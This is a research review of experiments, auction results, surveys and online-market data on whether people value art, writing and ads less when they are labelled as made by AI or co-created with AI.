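In 2023 Bellaiche and colleagues ran a second study, following the one described earlier, in which 148 people rated the same 30 AI images, randomly labelled as human-created or AI-created. On five-point scales, the "human-created" label raised ratings of liking by 0.24 points, beauty by 0.23, profundity by 0.37 and worth by 0.52. The gaps in profundity and worth were smaller among people with more positive attitudes towards AI.

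Participants also rated how much effort each picture seemed to have taken. With their other ratings held constant, each extra point of effort was associated with 0.23 more points of liking for human-labelled pictures and 0.11 more for AI-labelled ones. People seem to care less about effort when they think a machine made the picture. A co-created picture involves both human and machine effort, and a study with two labels can't show how viewers would weigh them.

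Millet and three colleagues ran four experiments for *Defending Humankind* (2023) to see who objects most to AI-made art. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, an AI label made art seem less creative and less awe-inspiring, especially to people who believe that creativity is uniquely human. It is hard to predict whether an artist's involvement in co-created work would reassure these people, or whether they would object to a machine having any part in something they think of as human.

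*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) is a meta-analysis of research on pictures. Knowing that AI was involved had a small negative effect on people's perception of a work (16 results from six studies) and on their emotions and valuations (94 results from 27 studies). It had a moderate negative effect on the knowledge and meaning they brought to the work (49 results from 26 studies). This fits the findings of Bellaiche and colleagues, whose labels affected judgments of profundity more than liking.

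De Rooij also found that the effect varied with people's age, the style of the art, the source of the images and the setting. Even with these factors accounted for, the studies' results differed by more than chance would explain, so De Rooij doubts that the bias is built into how people experience art. If the penalty varies this much among works labelled as fully AI-made, its average is a poor guide to how people judge co-created ones.

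The same preference appears in writing. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals, 2025) used texts based on Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one incident in many styles. Human judges favoured texts labelled as human-written by 13.7 percentage points. When AI models judged the texts, the gap was 34.3 points, which could matter to artists if competitions or platforms start using AI to screen entries.

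### A painting labelled as a collaboration

Horton and colleagues ran six experiments for their 2023 paper, with 2,965 participants in total. The last experiment, run in 2023, included co-created work. They ran the first two in 2017 and 2018, before most people had used an image generator.

In that last experiment, a representative sample of 527 Americans each saw two paintings, both of which were in fact generated with Midjourney. The label on the first painting credited either a human artist, Jamie Kendricks, or an AI program working alone. Everyone saw the same label on the second, which credited the artist Avery Taylor, collaborating with an AI program "capable of imagining and painting images entirely of its own accord".

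On average, people rated the collaborative painting below a painting labelled human-made and above one labelled AI-made. The researchers report that labelling the first painting AI-made rather than human-made lowered people's estimates of its monetary value by 62% and of the time it took to make by 77%, though nobody had to pay what they estimated.

This seems to support the proportional rule, but the result could have another explanation, because everyone who rated the collaborative painting had just rated another one. Horton and colleagues had already found that a human-labelled painting gets better ratings after an AI-labelled one, and two larger experiments, with 789 and 709 people, had confirmed this.

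A similar contrast could have raised the collaborative painting above the AI-made one and pushed it further below the human-made one. It could then have ranked between the two even if people who saw it alone would have valued it no more than AI-made work. Showing the collaborative painting first to a third group would have shown whether this happened.

Contrast clearly affected how much credit the artist got. Participants used a slider to divide the work between Taylor and the AI program. Those who had just seen an AI-made painting gave Taylor 54% of the credit on average, leaving nearly half for the AI, while those who had just seen a human-made one gave Taylor 37% (*d* = 0.71). Horton and colleagues therefore suggest that artists who use AI should encourage comparisons with art that AI made alone. A co-creator might get more credit in an exhibition of AI art than in one of hand-made paintings.

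The experiment also defined collaboration narrowly. The researchers wanted to study artists who share in making the work, so they excluded those who only write prompts, comparing them to the patrons who commissioned the Sistine Chapel ceiling and the *Mona Lisa*. But their label described a program that could do the whole job itself, so some participants may have suspected that it had. A painter who used AI only for a preliminary composition might do better than Taylor did, and someone who only typed a prompt might do worse.

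### Stories written with AI

The largest set of experiments on co-created work used fiction and poetry. For *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people between March 2023 and June 2024. In a typical experiment, each person read one text under one label, so contrast between labels could not affect the ratings.

*Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing*, an article from Michigan Ross, Berg's business school, reports that ratings fell by 6.2% on average. A story that would have scored 5.0 out of 7 as human writing would score about 4.7. This effect is much smaller than the 62% fall in estimated value in Horton's last experiment, but Raj and colleagues mostly asked about quality, creativity, enjoyment and appeal, and an AI label usually affects these less than it affects judged worth.

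Four of the experiments also told some readers that a person had written the text using AI:

| People analysed | Text they read | Result for the co-written label |
|---|---|---|
| 1,799 | Stories by ChatGPT | About as low as for AI alone |
| 856 | Stories by ChatGPT | About as low as for AI alone |
| 665 | Stories by ChatGPT | Slightly lower than for AI alone, but the difference could be chance |
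| 1,572 | Prize-winning stories by human writers | Almost exactly the same as for AI alone |

The last experiment is the most informative. It used stories that had won a *Writer's Digest* competition between 2018 and 2022, so their quality was not in doubt. Telling readers that AI had written a story lowered its appeal by 0.393 points, and telling them that a person had written it using AI lowered it by 0.390.

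In the first two experiments in the table, Raj and colleagues also varied who seemed to be in charge. They told some readers that a person had used AI as a tool, and others that AI had written the story as a tool used by people. The change in wording made no significant difference either.

These results contradict the proportional rule and fit the idea that any use of AI brings the full penalty. But they are less precise than the near-identical figures suggest. Judging by the published *p*-value of 0.976, the margin of error on the difference between the two penalties is roughly 0.2 points, so the penalty for co-written stories could be anywhere from about half to one and a half times the penalty for AI-written ones.

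It's also unclear whether the result applies as well to named artists with reputations. The human in these experiments was usually "a participant in a prior study", and readers learned nothing about what the person contributed. They had little reason to credit an anonymous stranger with the best parts. In Horton's experiment, the collaborator had a name and the title of artist, and the work was a painting supposedly on sale at a gallery. Any of these differences could help explain why the collaboration did better in Horton's experiment, as could the contrast between labels.

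### Attempts to reduce the penalty

Raj and colleagues tried many ways of changing the penalty. They varied whether a text was a poem or prose, whether it was in the first or third person, and whether its characters were humans, animals, aliens or robots. They asked some readers to judge artistry and others to judge quality and coherence. They also had people read articles about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities, and gave the AI a name, a gender and a picture.

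None of this worked reliably. In one experiment the penalty was smaller for stories about aliens, but the next experiment didn't confirm this. Giving the AI human traits made the penalty larger in an experiment with 864 people but had no significant effect in two follow-ups with about 900 people each. With so many tests, a few will look significant by chance. Results that rest on a single experiment, including several of Messer's, may also be due to chance.

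Most of these attempts changed the text or what readers knew about the AI, and none gave readers a detailed account of what the human had done. The results suggest that adding a human to the label isn't enough to reduce the penalty, but they don't rule out that a good account of the artist's process could.

The experiments also help explain why co-created work suffers. Whenever Raj and colleagues measured how authentic a text seemed, the AI label lowered authenticity, and the penalty was no longer significant once they adjusted for authenticity. In two experiments they also measured whether readers felt that AI threatened their human identity, and found no such role for that feeling. This counts against the idea, suggested by the title *Defending Humankind*, that readers are mainly defending human uniqueness. Authenticity is also Messer's main explanation, and it would apply to co-created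 work because readers can't tell which parts express the author. As in Messer's experiments, though, people rated authenticity in the same questionnaire as everything else, which weakens the evidence.

In one experiment, readers could give up a $0.10 bonus to read another sample, and the AI label had no significant effect on how many did so. This agrees with the research on incentivised bids but supports it only weakly, because the plain AI label didn't significantly lower the appeal of the writing in that experiment either.

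The penalty does not appear to have been a brief reaction to new technology. Raj, Berg and Seamans's first paper on the subject, *Art-ificial Intelligence*, came out in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, and reported that disclosure had no meaningful effect. Their later experiments repeatedly found a penalty, including in June 2024. They suggest that the results may have changed because the novelty wore off, or because later AI-written texts were better and readers responded to them differently. Neither explanation implies that people would get used to co-created writing and stop penalizing it. However, the data end in mid-2024, and AI assistance with writing has become far more common since.

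Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied AI assistance directly in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* Disclosing the assistance lowered average quality ratings and often made readers disagree more about the same piece. Disclosure could also significantly reduce the share of top-ranked pieces that contained AI-generated content.

The effect on the top ranks matters to artists who depend on prizes and open calls. If scores follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.3 standard deviations would cut the share of an artist's entries that score high enough for the top tenth from 10% to about 6%. Greater disagreement among jurors could soften this effect where a single enthusiastic juror can shortlist a work.

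### Do side-by-side labels exaggerate the penalty?

If comparison creates the penalty, an artist whose work is shown alone should face a smaller one. Horton and colleagues found that removing the comparison eliminated the penalty for some judgements, but not for skill or estimated price.

By contrast, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* that rating works separately can miss a real preference. They asked 250 people to rate art on a scale and 102 others to choose between two works. The two methods gave conflicting results, and people tended to prefer human art when they had to choose. They also conclude that choosing between works is closer to how people encounter art outside the laboratory.

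Both arguments have some merit, because a choice can show which work a person prefers without showing how strongly. Suppose 100 people would each rate a human-made painting 6.1 and a co-created one 6.0. If each person can take only one, all 100 take the human-made painting. An artist selling co-created work next to very similar hand-made work could lose many sales even if buyers' preference is weak, but the same preference might hardly matter to an artist whose work has no close substitute.

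Having to choose between a human work and an AI work doesn't in itself make people favour the human one. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025) also showed people pairs of human and AI works, and found a significant preference for the AI ones. A separate group identified the AI work in each pair more often than chance, so people could see some difference and still prefer the AI work.

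Participants who guess the purpose of a study could also inflate the results. In the experiments by Bellaiche and colleagues, participants had to confirm whether the label said "human" or "AI" for each of 30 pictures, which made the purpose easy to guess. Horton and colleagues disguised the purpose better in their later experiments by saying that a private gallery wanted customers' impressions. Raj and colleagues said only that the study was about how readers evaluate written content, and showed each person only one label. All three teams found a penalty for the AI label, so guessing probably doesn't explain all of it. But a reader who sees that ChatGPT wrote a poem can still guess what the researchers are studying.

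A study's purpose is even easier to guess when people rate the same picture twice. In *Detecting Metadata-Conditioned Response Drift*, 92 participants rated four AI images without labels and then again with labels, and the change in their ratings depended on the label. Only the labels were new, so participants could easily work out what the second round was for. That could have exaggerated the labels' effect, but people also like to appear consistent, which could have kept their second ratings close to their first. The design can't show which influence was stronger.

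### When nobody has said who made the work

Outside experiments, people often see a work before they learn how it was made. Chen and colleagues used the online test described earlier to study what people assume in this situation. After judging all 50 pictures, 9,152 people named one of them as their favourite. Of these people, 76.6% had judged their favourite to be human-made, whereas other respondents judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time.

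The researchers then allowed for the fact that some people say "human" more often than others and some pictures look more human than others. In simplified form, their model is:

chance of answering "human" = the person's general tendency + the picture's general appearance + 22.1 percentage points if it is the person's favourite

People were more likely to think a human had made a picture if they had chosen it as their favourite. This was true of every picture, and the gap was about as large for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4). The most popular favourite, *Riverside Cafe*, was AI-made, but 88% of the people who chose it thought a human had made it, compared with 67% of everyone else.

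The 22.1 points are an association, because the researchers didn't change what anyone liked or believed. People may enjoy a picture more when they think a human made it, or they may take their enjoyment as a sign that a human did. Something else, such as a sense that the picture has a purpose, could encourage both. People also named a favourite only after making all their judgements, so some may have picked a picture they had already called human to keep their answers consistent.

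Chen and colleagues partly addressed the order problem with data from an earlier poetry experiment, in which 230 people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. For each extra point out of 7 that they gave a poem for quality, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess "human". But readers could have suspected that a poem was by AI before they rated it, so this order doesn't prove that liking came first.

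Whatever the cause, this pattern affects what disclosure does after a good first impression. Among people whose favourite was AI-made, 68% believed that a human had made it, as did 80% of those with the lowest opinion of AI art. Disclosure would therefore contradict what most of these people believed, and it would most often surprise those who dislike AI art most.

Chen and colleagues never asked respondents to rate the pictures again after revealing whether AI had made them, so their data can't show how much the admirers would change their minds. They cite an experiment by Popescu and colleagues, *From Code to Canvas* (2026), which found that people lowered their ratings of an image after learning that AI had made it.

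Viewers might be less shocked to learn that a work was co-created with AI than that it was AI-made, since those who assumed a human made it were partly right. The test couldn't measure this, because people could answer only "human" or "AI". The two categories also weren't clearly separate, because the 26 AI pictures came from people who make AI art, some of whom may have put a lot of their own work into the images.

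### Art experts and collectors

Most of these participants were ordinary internet users, while a few collectors, dealers and critics can have a large influence on an artist's prices and reputation. Chen and colleagues have some data on people who consider themselves experts:

| Self-described familiarity | People | Pictures judged correctly | Extra chance of calling a favourite "human" |
|---|---|---|---|
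| Almost none with human art | 1,512 | 59.0% | 20.0 points |
| Human art is their job or greatest passion | 379 | 66.9% | 22.8 points |
| Almost none with AI art | 1,429 | 58.1% | 21.8 points |
| AI art is their job or greatest passion | 63 | 63.9% | 7.4 points |

Experts in human art were better at spotting AI pictures, but they were just as likely as others to assume that a human had made the one they loved. Only experts in AI art showed a clearly weaker link between loving a picture and assuming a human had made it. They may have known from experience that a generator can produce something they love. There were only 63 of them, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The respondents were readers of one blog who chose to take the test, so the self-described experts among them may not resemble gallery professionals.

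In Horton's fourth experiment, accounting for people's experience in the arts made little difference to the results. Human-labelled work got a boost from following AI-labelled work, and this boost was slightly larger among people with more artistic experience, but the difference could be due to chance.

Results are mixed on whether familiarity with AI changes how people react to its use. Li and colleagues found that familiarity with AI and confidence in one's own writing both changed how people reacted to AI-assisted writing. Raj and colleagues, who had many more participants, found no consistent effect of familiarity with AI tools or of demographics. Attitudes may matter more than experience, since a person can use AI every day at work and still not want it used in a novel.

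Chiarella and colleagues (2022) tested people closer to the art market. They showed visitors at an art fair two abstract paintings, both by humans, and randomly labelled one as AI-made. People tended to prefer the one labelled human-made. This suggests the bias isn't limited to people filling in surveys at home, but fair visitors may not be buyers, and the study had no co-created label. None of the experiments in this section included collectors as a group, so they provide no direct evidence of how collectors respond to an artist they already follow.

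The setting may matter as much as the audience. In PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, De Rooij says the bias seemed particularly strong in online studies, which make up most of the evidence on co-created work. De Rooij now has funding to repeat the research in places such as galleries and museums, with works that better reflect how artists use AI, and expects the first results in late 2026.

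## Do auction prices show a discount for AI involvement?

Unlike studies of ratings, auction results record what some collectors paid. A few openly AI-assisted works have sold for more than $1 million, while others by well-known artists have failed to sell. These results don't show a general discount for AI involvement, but they can't rule one out, because nobody knows what the same works would have sold for without AI.

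### Christie's AI sale

Christie's held "Augmented Intelligence", its first auction devoted to AI art, from 20 February to 5 March 2025. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (van Heerden, 2025) lists the results for all 34 lots and reports a total of $728,784. Refik Anadol's *Machine Hallucinations – ISS Dreams – A* accounted for $277,200 of that total. Half of the lots that sold went for less than $10,400.

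Artists had tried to stop the sale with an open letter, signed by about 6,500 people, which argued that many of the works relied on commercial AI models trained on copyrighted art without permission. Michigan Public's *Christie's AI art auction inspires protests* reports that Nicole Sales Giles, Christie's director of digital art, called this "influence. Not theft". The objection didn't apply equally to every lot. Herrington notes in *Creative progress or mass theft?* that Anadol worked from publicly available NASA data. The protest may have put some bidders off or attracted others through the publicity.

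An auction house publishes an estimate of what it expects each lot to fetch. Estimates normally leave out the buyer's fee, but the reported prices seem to include a fee of 26%, because dividing them by 1.26 gives round numbers. Taking the fee out makes the results look weaker:

| | Above estimate | Within estimate | Below estimate | No price reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price with fee | 9 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
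| Winning bid without fee | 4 | 10 | 14 | 6 |

The six lots without a price presumably didn't sell. They include Pindar Van Arman's *Emerging Faces*, which Christie's had expected to fetch at least $180,000. If so, 28 of the 34 lots sold, or 82%. Christie's sold 87% of its lots across all auctions in the first half of 2025, according to Artdaily's *Christie's reports $4.5 billion first half as auction sales rise 71 percent* (2026). With so few lots, the difference means little. At the 87% rate, a sale of this size would have six or more unsold lots over a quarter of the time.

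The bids provide slightly better evidence of weak demand. Winning bids totaled 107% of the sold lots' low estimates, or 92% without Anadol's work. The figure for Christie's as a whole was 124% in the first half of 2026, though that was a stronger year for the market. If Christie's includes unsold lots in its figure, the comparable figure for the AI sale is 72%.

The sale was somewhat disappointing, but that doesn't show a discount for AI. Christie's specialists knew how the artists had made the works when they set the estimates, so the estimates may already have reflected any discount. Suppose a picture would fetch $20,000 if a person had made it alone, and the specialists expect only $10,000 because AI was involved. If it sells for $10,000, it meets its estimate even though it sold for half of what it would have fetched without AI.

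### Co-created works in the sale

*Golden Breath* is a useful example of co-creation because the human and AI contributions are clearly separate. The AI model Keke produced the image, and the Sable Collective, a group of UK-based painters led by Nicolas Archer, painted it by hand. The winning bid of $17,000 fell within the estimate of $15,000 to $20,000, and the fee brought the price to $21,420.

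That division of labour resembles the account in Messer's first experiment in which AI supplied the idea and the composition and a human painted the canvas. But Messer's readers judged a human artist who had used AI, whereas Christie's presented Keke as the artist. The price also covered the digital image, so it doesn't show what the hand-painting was worth.

Other lots combined human and machine work in different ways:

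| Lot | How the artists worked | Estimate | Winning bid without fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refik Anadol, *Machine Hallucinations – ISS Dreams – A* | AI model using 1.2 million images from the International Space Station and satellites | $150,000–200,000 | $220,000 |
| Sougwen Chung, *Study 33* | Painting robot responding to the artist's brain activity and movements | $20,000–30,000 | $20,000 |
| Grimes and three collaborators, *Marie Antoinette After the Singularity* | Woven tapestries based on AI images | $40,000–60,000 | $20,000 |
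| Sofia Crespo and Anna Ridler, *Long Short Term Memories* | AI used with photographs the artists took in South America | $15,000–20,000 | $8,000 |

Crespo and Ridler used their own pictures, and Messer and Khan and colleagues found that people give artists more credit for doing this. The work still sold for about half its low estimate. This doesn't refute the experiments, because the specialists may already have accounted for the artists' method when they set the estimate, and a single lot can sell for little because one interested collector didn't bid.

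### Robots, records and falling prices

On 7 November 2024, a few months before the Christie's sale, Sotheby's sold a portrait of the computer scientist Alan Turing by Ai-Da, a humanoid robot. It fetched nearly $1.1 million against an estimate of about $150,000, as The Express Tribune's *Will a robot artist's €1M painting change art forever?* (2024) reports. Sotheby's billed the sale as the first auction of an artwork by a humanoid robot, a novelty that later works can't repeat. Henrik Hanstein, who runs a German auction house, warned that the price "could be a fluke".

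Van Heerden attributes part of the portrait's success to the way its makers presented it. Ai-Da has a face and clothes, gives interviews, and draws in front of audiences, so buyers can easily think of the robot as an artist with intentions.

A robot performance, however, doesn't guarantee a high price. The centrepiece of the Christie's sale was a canvas by Alexander Reben that a robot painted during the auction, adding one square inch for every $100 bid. The top estimate was $1,728,000, but the work sold for $8,190, and the robot stopped after painting a small human handprint on a nearly empty canvas.

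Some artists who once set records have since sold for far less. Hiscox's *Art and AI Report 2024* (2024), which the insurer produced with the research firm ArtTactic, lists the highest auction prices up to mid-2024. Five of the six AI works in its top ten are by Anadol. Combining those figures with later results gives:

| Artist | Earlier sale | Later sale |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | $432,500 (October 2018) | $35,280 (July 2024) |
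| Refik Anadol | $2,353,251 (October 2021) | $277,200 (March 2025) |
| Robbie Barrat | $842,133 (March 2022) | No price reported for a joint work with Ronan Barrot, estimated at $10,000–15,000 (March 2025) |

Disclosure can't explain these falls, because buyers knew about the AI at both dates. The works differ, and Obvious's later pictures lacked the novelty of *Edmond de Belamy*. Four of the nine Obvious works offered at auction after 2018 failed to sell. Anadol's and Barrat's high prices also came during the boom in NFTs (blockchain tokens that record ownership of a digital item), which Hiscox says peaked in 2021–22.

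Comparing a price with its estimate is also a poor way to detect a discount. Obvious's work in the 2024 sale, for example, sold for more than three times its top estimate of $10,000, but for 92% less than *Edmond de Belamy*.

### A real Monet with an AI label

In May 2026 the anonymous artist SHL0MS posted on the social network X a detail from a water-lily painting that Monet made around 1915. SHL0MS said it was an AI image in the style of Monet and asked people to explain why it was inferior to a real Monet. The picture carried the platform's "Made with AI" label.

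Thousands of people replied. AInauten News' *What Makes AI Art Worth Collecting?* (2026), a summary of an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, reports that SHL0MS received more than 600 critiques of features such as colour, depth and light. SHL0MS then revealed the source and sold an NFT of the image, titled *Inferior Image*. Fakewhale's *The Fake AI Image That Was Actually Monet* (2026) reports that the NFT drew 28 bids and sold for 18.99 ether (a cryptocurrency), or $42,897.

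The replies vividly illustrate how a label can affect what people see, but they are weak evidence of how often it does. SHL0MS told people that the picture was inferior and asked them only to explain why. Nobody asked a second group to find fault with the same picture under Monet's name, and that group might also have found many faults. SHL0MS also steered the discussion. In an interview for *How SHL0MS Turned a Monet Water Lilies Painting Into Viral Performance Art* (Meier, 2026), the artist describes replying to people until they gave a detailed critique, then collecting the best critiques in one place.

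The sale is even weaker evidence of how buyers value AI-assisted art, because by then everyone knew that Monet had painted the picture. Anyone can download a copy from Wikimedia, so the buyer was paying for a token of a famous argument. The buyer, known as Jediwolf, also collects early AI art and was not a typical member of the public.

### Who buys AI art and which works reach auction

Jediwolf's purchase is one example of the selection problem. People who dislike AI art don't bid at an AI auction, so the prices come only from people who are open to it. Giles told Michigan Public that demand was growing especially among people who work in blockchain, cryptocurrency and venture capital. Their bids are poor evidence of what a collector of landscape paintings would do if a favourite painter started using AI.

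Auction houses also choose what to sell, which can hide a discount. Suppose 100 paintings would each be worth $10,000 if their artists hadn't used AI. Disclosure leaves 50 of them unaffected and cuts the other 50 to $2,000, for an average loss of 40%. If an auction house accepts only works worth at least $5,000, it sells the first 50 for $10,000 each, and its records show no discount.

Artists can also choose whether to disclose. Art Basel explained in July 2026 that the European Union's AI Act requires galleries and auction houses to label art made with AI only if it meets the legal definition of a deepfake. Artists who expect disclosure to hurt sales can therefore often say nothing, so the recorded prices of AI art tend to come from artists who treat AI as a selling point.

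Some sales leave no public price. In *Wealthy Gen Z collectors are the art market’s biggest spenders, survey finds*, Porterfield (2026) reports on a 2026 survey of wealthy collectors and says that a growing number buy directly from artists.

Some biases could make AI involvement appear to lower prices when it doesn't. Most lots in the Christie's sale were NFTs, some with a physical work attached, so someone comparing their prices with those of ordinary oil paintings could mistake the slump in NFTs for a penalty on AI.

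### Comparing the same artist before and after

Comparing each artist's prices before and after they disclosed using AI would be a better use of market data, because it removes differences in fame between artists. Artists who never used AI could be the comparison group, as the closed markets were in Goldberg and Lam's difference-in-differences study of stock images.

Suppose two painters sell canvases of similar size:

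| | Price in 2023 | Price in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painter A, who disclosed AI use in 2024 | $10,000 | $9,000 | −10% |
| Painter B, who never used AI | $4,000 | $4,800 | +20% |

Someone who looked only at 2025 would see an AI-assisted painting selling for $9,000 and another painting selling for $4,800, and might conclude that AI nearly doubles the price. But Painter A was already more expensive. Painter A's own prices fell by 10%, during a period when the market seems to have risen by 20%. Without the disclosure, we would expect a price of $12,000:

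discount = 1 − 9,000 / (10,000 × 1.2) = 25%

A regression does the same calculation for many artists and sales at once:

log(price) = artist + year + size and medium + *b* × AI

"AI" is 1 for works sold with AI use disclosed and 0 for the rest. The "artist" term accounts for each artist's usual price level, and the "year" term accounts for changes in the market. Prices are on a logarithmic scale so that *b* measures a percentage change. In the example, the 25% discount corresponds to a *b* of about −0.29.

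Even this would not isolate the disclosure penalty, because Painter A's new pictures may be better or worse than the old ones. Resales of a single painting would avoid that problem. Suppose a collector buys a canvas for $8,000, the artist later reveals that AI composed it, and it resells for $7,200 after the market has risen by 20%. The shortfall from the expected $9,600 is again 25%, and it is easier to attribute to the disclosure because the painting hasn't changed.

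An artist might turn to AI because sales are already slipping, in which case a later fall in prices would have happened anyway. To check for this, researchers would need several years of earlier prices. They would also need to include works that failed to sell, since leaving them out would hide the worst losses.

The larger obstacle is the small number of sales. If prices for an artist's similar works typically vary by about half, researchers would need roughly 50 sales with AI and 50 without to have a good chance of detecting a 25% discount, according to the formula used for the experiments. Obvious had nine works at auction between 2019 and mid-2024. The group also built its name on AI, so it has no earlier sales of work made without AI for comparison. A study would have to pool sales from many artists who adopted AI in mid-career.

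### What collectors tell surveys

Surveys can reach collectors who stay away from AI auctions. Between April and June 2024, ArtTactic asked 210 collectors and 243 "art enthusiasts" the same questions about AI-generated art for Hiscox. The enthusiasts were people with a general interest in art who mostly buy it as decoration.

| | Collectors | Enthusiasts |
|---|---|---|
| Have bought AI-generated art | 2% | 28% |
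| Might buy it | 29% | 52% |
| Would not buy it | 55% | 14% |
| Think it could become as valuable as human-made art | 16% | 56% |
| Want it clearly distinguished from human-made work | 82% | 76% |

The 2% of collectors who had bought AI art amounts to about four people. The enthusiasts' 28% is hard to interpret because Hiscox suspects that many of them had paid for pictures they made with tools such as Midjourney, rather than for an artist's work.

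The results apply only loosely to co-created art. Hiscox defined AI-generated art to include work made "in collaboration with human artists", but didn't report separate answers for it. Many respondents were probably thinking of images with little human input, since 60% of collectors worried about a lack of emotional connection, which Hiscox links to the absence of a human hand. The survey also found that 57% of collectors would consider the artist's reputation when deciding whether to buy, which suggests that an established artist who takes up AI might lose less than the headline figures imply.

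A more recent survey asked specifically about AI assistance, but it asked galleries instead of collectors. In February 2026, the online art marketplace Artsy (2026) heard from more than 300 gallery professionals. Of these, 16% said that collectors "actively avoid" works made with AI assistance, 15% had seen curiosity that didn't necessarily lead to a purchase, and 41% said the subject rarely came up.

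These are shares of galleries, so they don't mean that 16% of collectors avoid AI-assisted work. 61% of the galleries said that none of their artists used AI in their art, which may also explain why the subject rarely comes up. Galleries don't agree on what counts as AI art. Artsy found that 28% had no formal definition, while others counted only works with a mainly AI-generated composition. *Golden Breath* would meet that definition because AI generated its composition, but a painting whose artist had only brainstormed with a chatbot would not. *Artificial Intelligence in the Art Market* (Shaheen and Gierhart, 2026) adds that works combining human and machine input complicate questions of authorship and ownership as well as valuation. Buyers might therefore offer less because of legal doubts, even if they had no objection to the picture.

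The best-known collector survey, by Art Basel and the bank UBS, has so far provided little evidence on whether AI involvement lowers prices. *HNWI Spending on Art*, from the 2025 edition, breaks down wealthy collectors' spending by medium, with paintings taking the largest share at 27%. The AI findings that the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported from the 2026 edition concern AI as a shopping aid. The share of wealthy collectors using AI tools for advice on art rose from 4% in 2024 to 22% in 2026, according to 齐 (2026), in *中国内地购藏意向全球居首，Z世代成消费主力*. Collectors who use AI for advice may still want art made without it.

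The 2026 survey also found that Generation Z collectors spent an average of $347,000 on fine art in 2025, nearly three times the overall average. If younger buyers minded AI less, their growing share of spending might shrink any discount. Hiscox found younger collectors more excited about AI in general, but 67% of them still considered AI-generated art less important than human work, compared with 69% of older collectors. Experience made a bigger difference than age. Only 44% of people who had been collecting for less than three years held that view.

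## Do buyers in online markets avoid work labelled as AI?

Few AI-assisted works reach auction, but online markets record millions of clicks, pledges and purchases. In several of these markets, people responded less to work labelled as AI, with drops ranging from about 7% in likes on TikTok to about 40% in money pledged on Kickstarter. However, the studies that best isolate the label's effect tested things few people would call art.

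### Banner ads

A field test of banner ads comes closest to a label experiment in a real market. In the study, summarised in NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*, Anindya Ghose and three co-authors compared ads by human experts, the same ads modified by generative AI, and ads that AI had created from scratch. The AI-created ads got up to 19% more clicks per view than the human ones. When viewers were told that AI had made an ad, clicks fell by 31.5%.

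The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* adds that the 31.5% is relative to human ads without a label. If so, the label did more damage than that figure suggests. For every 100 clicks on a human ad, the unlabelled AI ad would get 119 and the labelled one 68.5:

label effect = 68.5 / 119 − 1 ≈ −42%

NYU Stern's wording suggests instead that the 31.5% is the difference between AI ads with and without the label. The labelled ad would then get about 82 clicks, still fewer than the human ad.

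Both figures are uncertain because few people click on banners. Dataiads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025* (2025), an article by a marketing company, reports that the test covered 105,999 ad views. If 1 in 200 views led to a click, there would be about 530 clicks. If those were split evenly across four versions of the ad, the margin of error would run from a fall of about 10% to a fall of about 50%.

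The AI-modified ads, the nearest equivalent to co-created art, did no better than the human originals even without a label. The Decoder reports that an "AI-edited" label also hurt performance, but gives no separate figure for that effect.

Ads are a poor stand-in for art in one important respect, because people who see an ad aren't deciding whether to own the picture. An AI label on a shampoo ad may also make them doubt what the shampoo looks like or does, whereas a landscape painting doesn't have to be accurate in that way.

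Viewers may also react to AI when there is no label. *AI in Disguise* (Netzer, 2026) compares AI and human images in 4,633 "sibling ads", which the same advertisers ran under the same conditions. The AI images got more clicks, but only if they didn't look AI-generated. This doesn't prove that suspicion of AI put people off, because images that look AI-generated may also be worse images.

### Kickstarter's disclosure rule

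Kickstarter, a website where people fund projects in advance, provides evidence about real spending. Since 29 August 2023, it has required creators to state whether and how they used AI, and it shows their answers on the project page. The rule covers AI assistance as well as full generation.

Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, analysed 35,832 campaigns that ended between August 2022 and August 2024. They used the same difference-in-differences method as Goldberg and Lam, comparing projects that mentioned AI in their title or description with all others. After the rule, AI-related projects raised 39.8% less money and attracted 23.9% fewer backers than the trend in other projects would predict.

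These figures don't strictly measure a disclosure penalty, because they compare different projects before and after the rule. AI tools spread quickly during those two years, and some of the people who started using them may have launched weaker projects.

Many of the AI-related projects also did not disclose AI use. Across all campaigns, 1,220 disclosed it, and Wang and Liang's keywords identified 1,185 of them. If AI-related campaigns were spread evenly over the two years, about 3,000 ended after the rule, so only about four in ten disclosed AI use. Either disclosure caused a drop of much more than 39.8% for those campaigns, or something else was also making AI-related projects less popular.

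As a check, Wang and Liang matched the campaigns that disclosed AI use with similar ones from before the rule, and found a larger fall of about 63%. But the earlier campaigns may not have used AI, so this figure may combine the effect of disclosing AI use with the effect of using it.

The way creators disclosed AI use also mattered. Campaigns raised less when AI had done most of the main work, and more when the disclosure was specific or sounded personal and honest. Highly enthusiastic disclosures went with less money. Since creators who write careful disclosures may also run better campaigns, Wang and Liang tested the wording in four online experiments. Each participant read a real project description with one of two versions of its disclosure, and rated their willingness to pledge and the creator's competence out of 7:

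| Change in the disclosure | Willingness to pledge | Creator's competence |
|---|---|---|
| From little AI use to heavy use | 4.6 → 1.9 | 5.8 → 2.6 |
| From vague to specific | 3.2 → 4.8 | 3.8 → 5.8 |
| From impersonal to personal and honest | 2.7 → 4.3 | 3.7 → 5.1 |
| From moderate to very enthusiastic | 4.6 → 3.2 | 5.4 → 3.6 |

The extent of AI use had the largest effect on both the pledge and the creator's standing. In contrast, Raj and colleagues found that readers of stories penalised AI assistance about as much as full AI authorship. But those readers learned nothing about what the human had contributed, whereas Kickstarter creators explain it in their disclosures.

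The experiments were small, with about 33 people per version in the analysis, and nobody pledged real money. Every version disclosed AI use, so the experiments show which disclosures do the least harm, but not how a project would do without disclosure.

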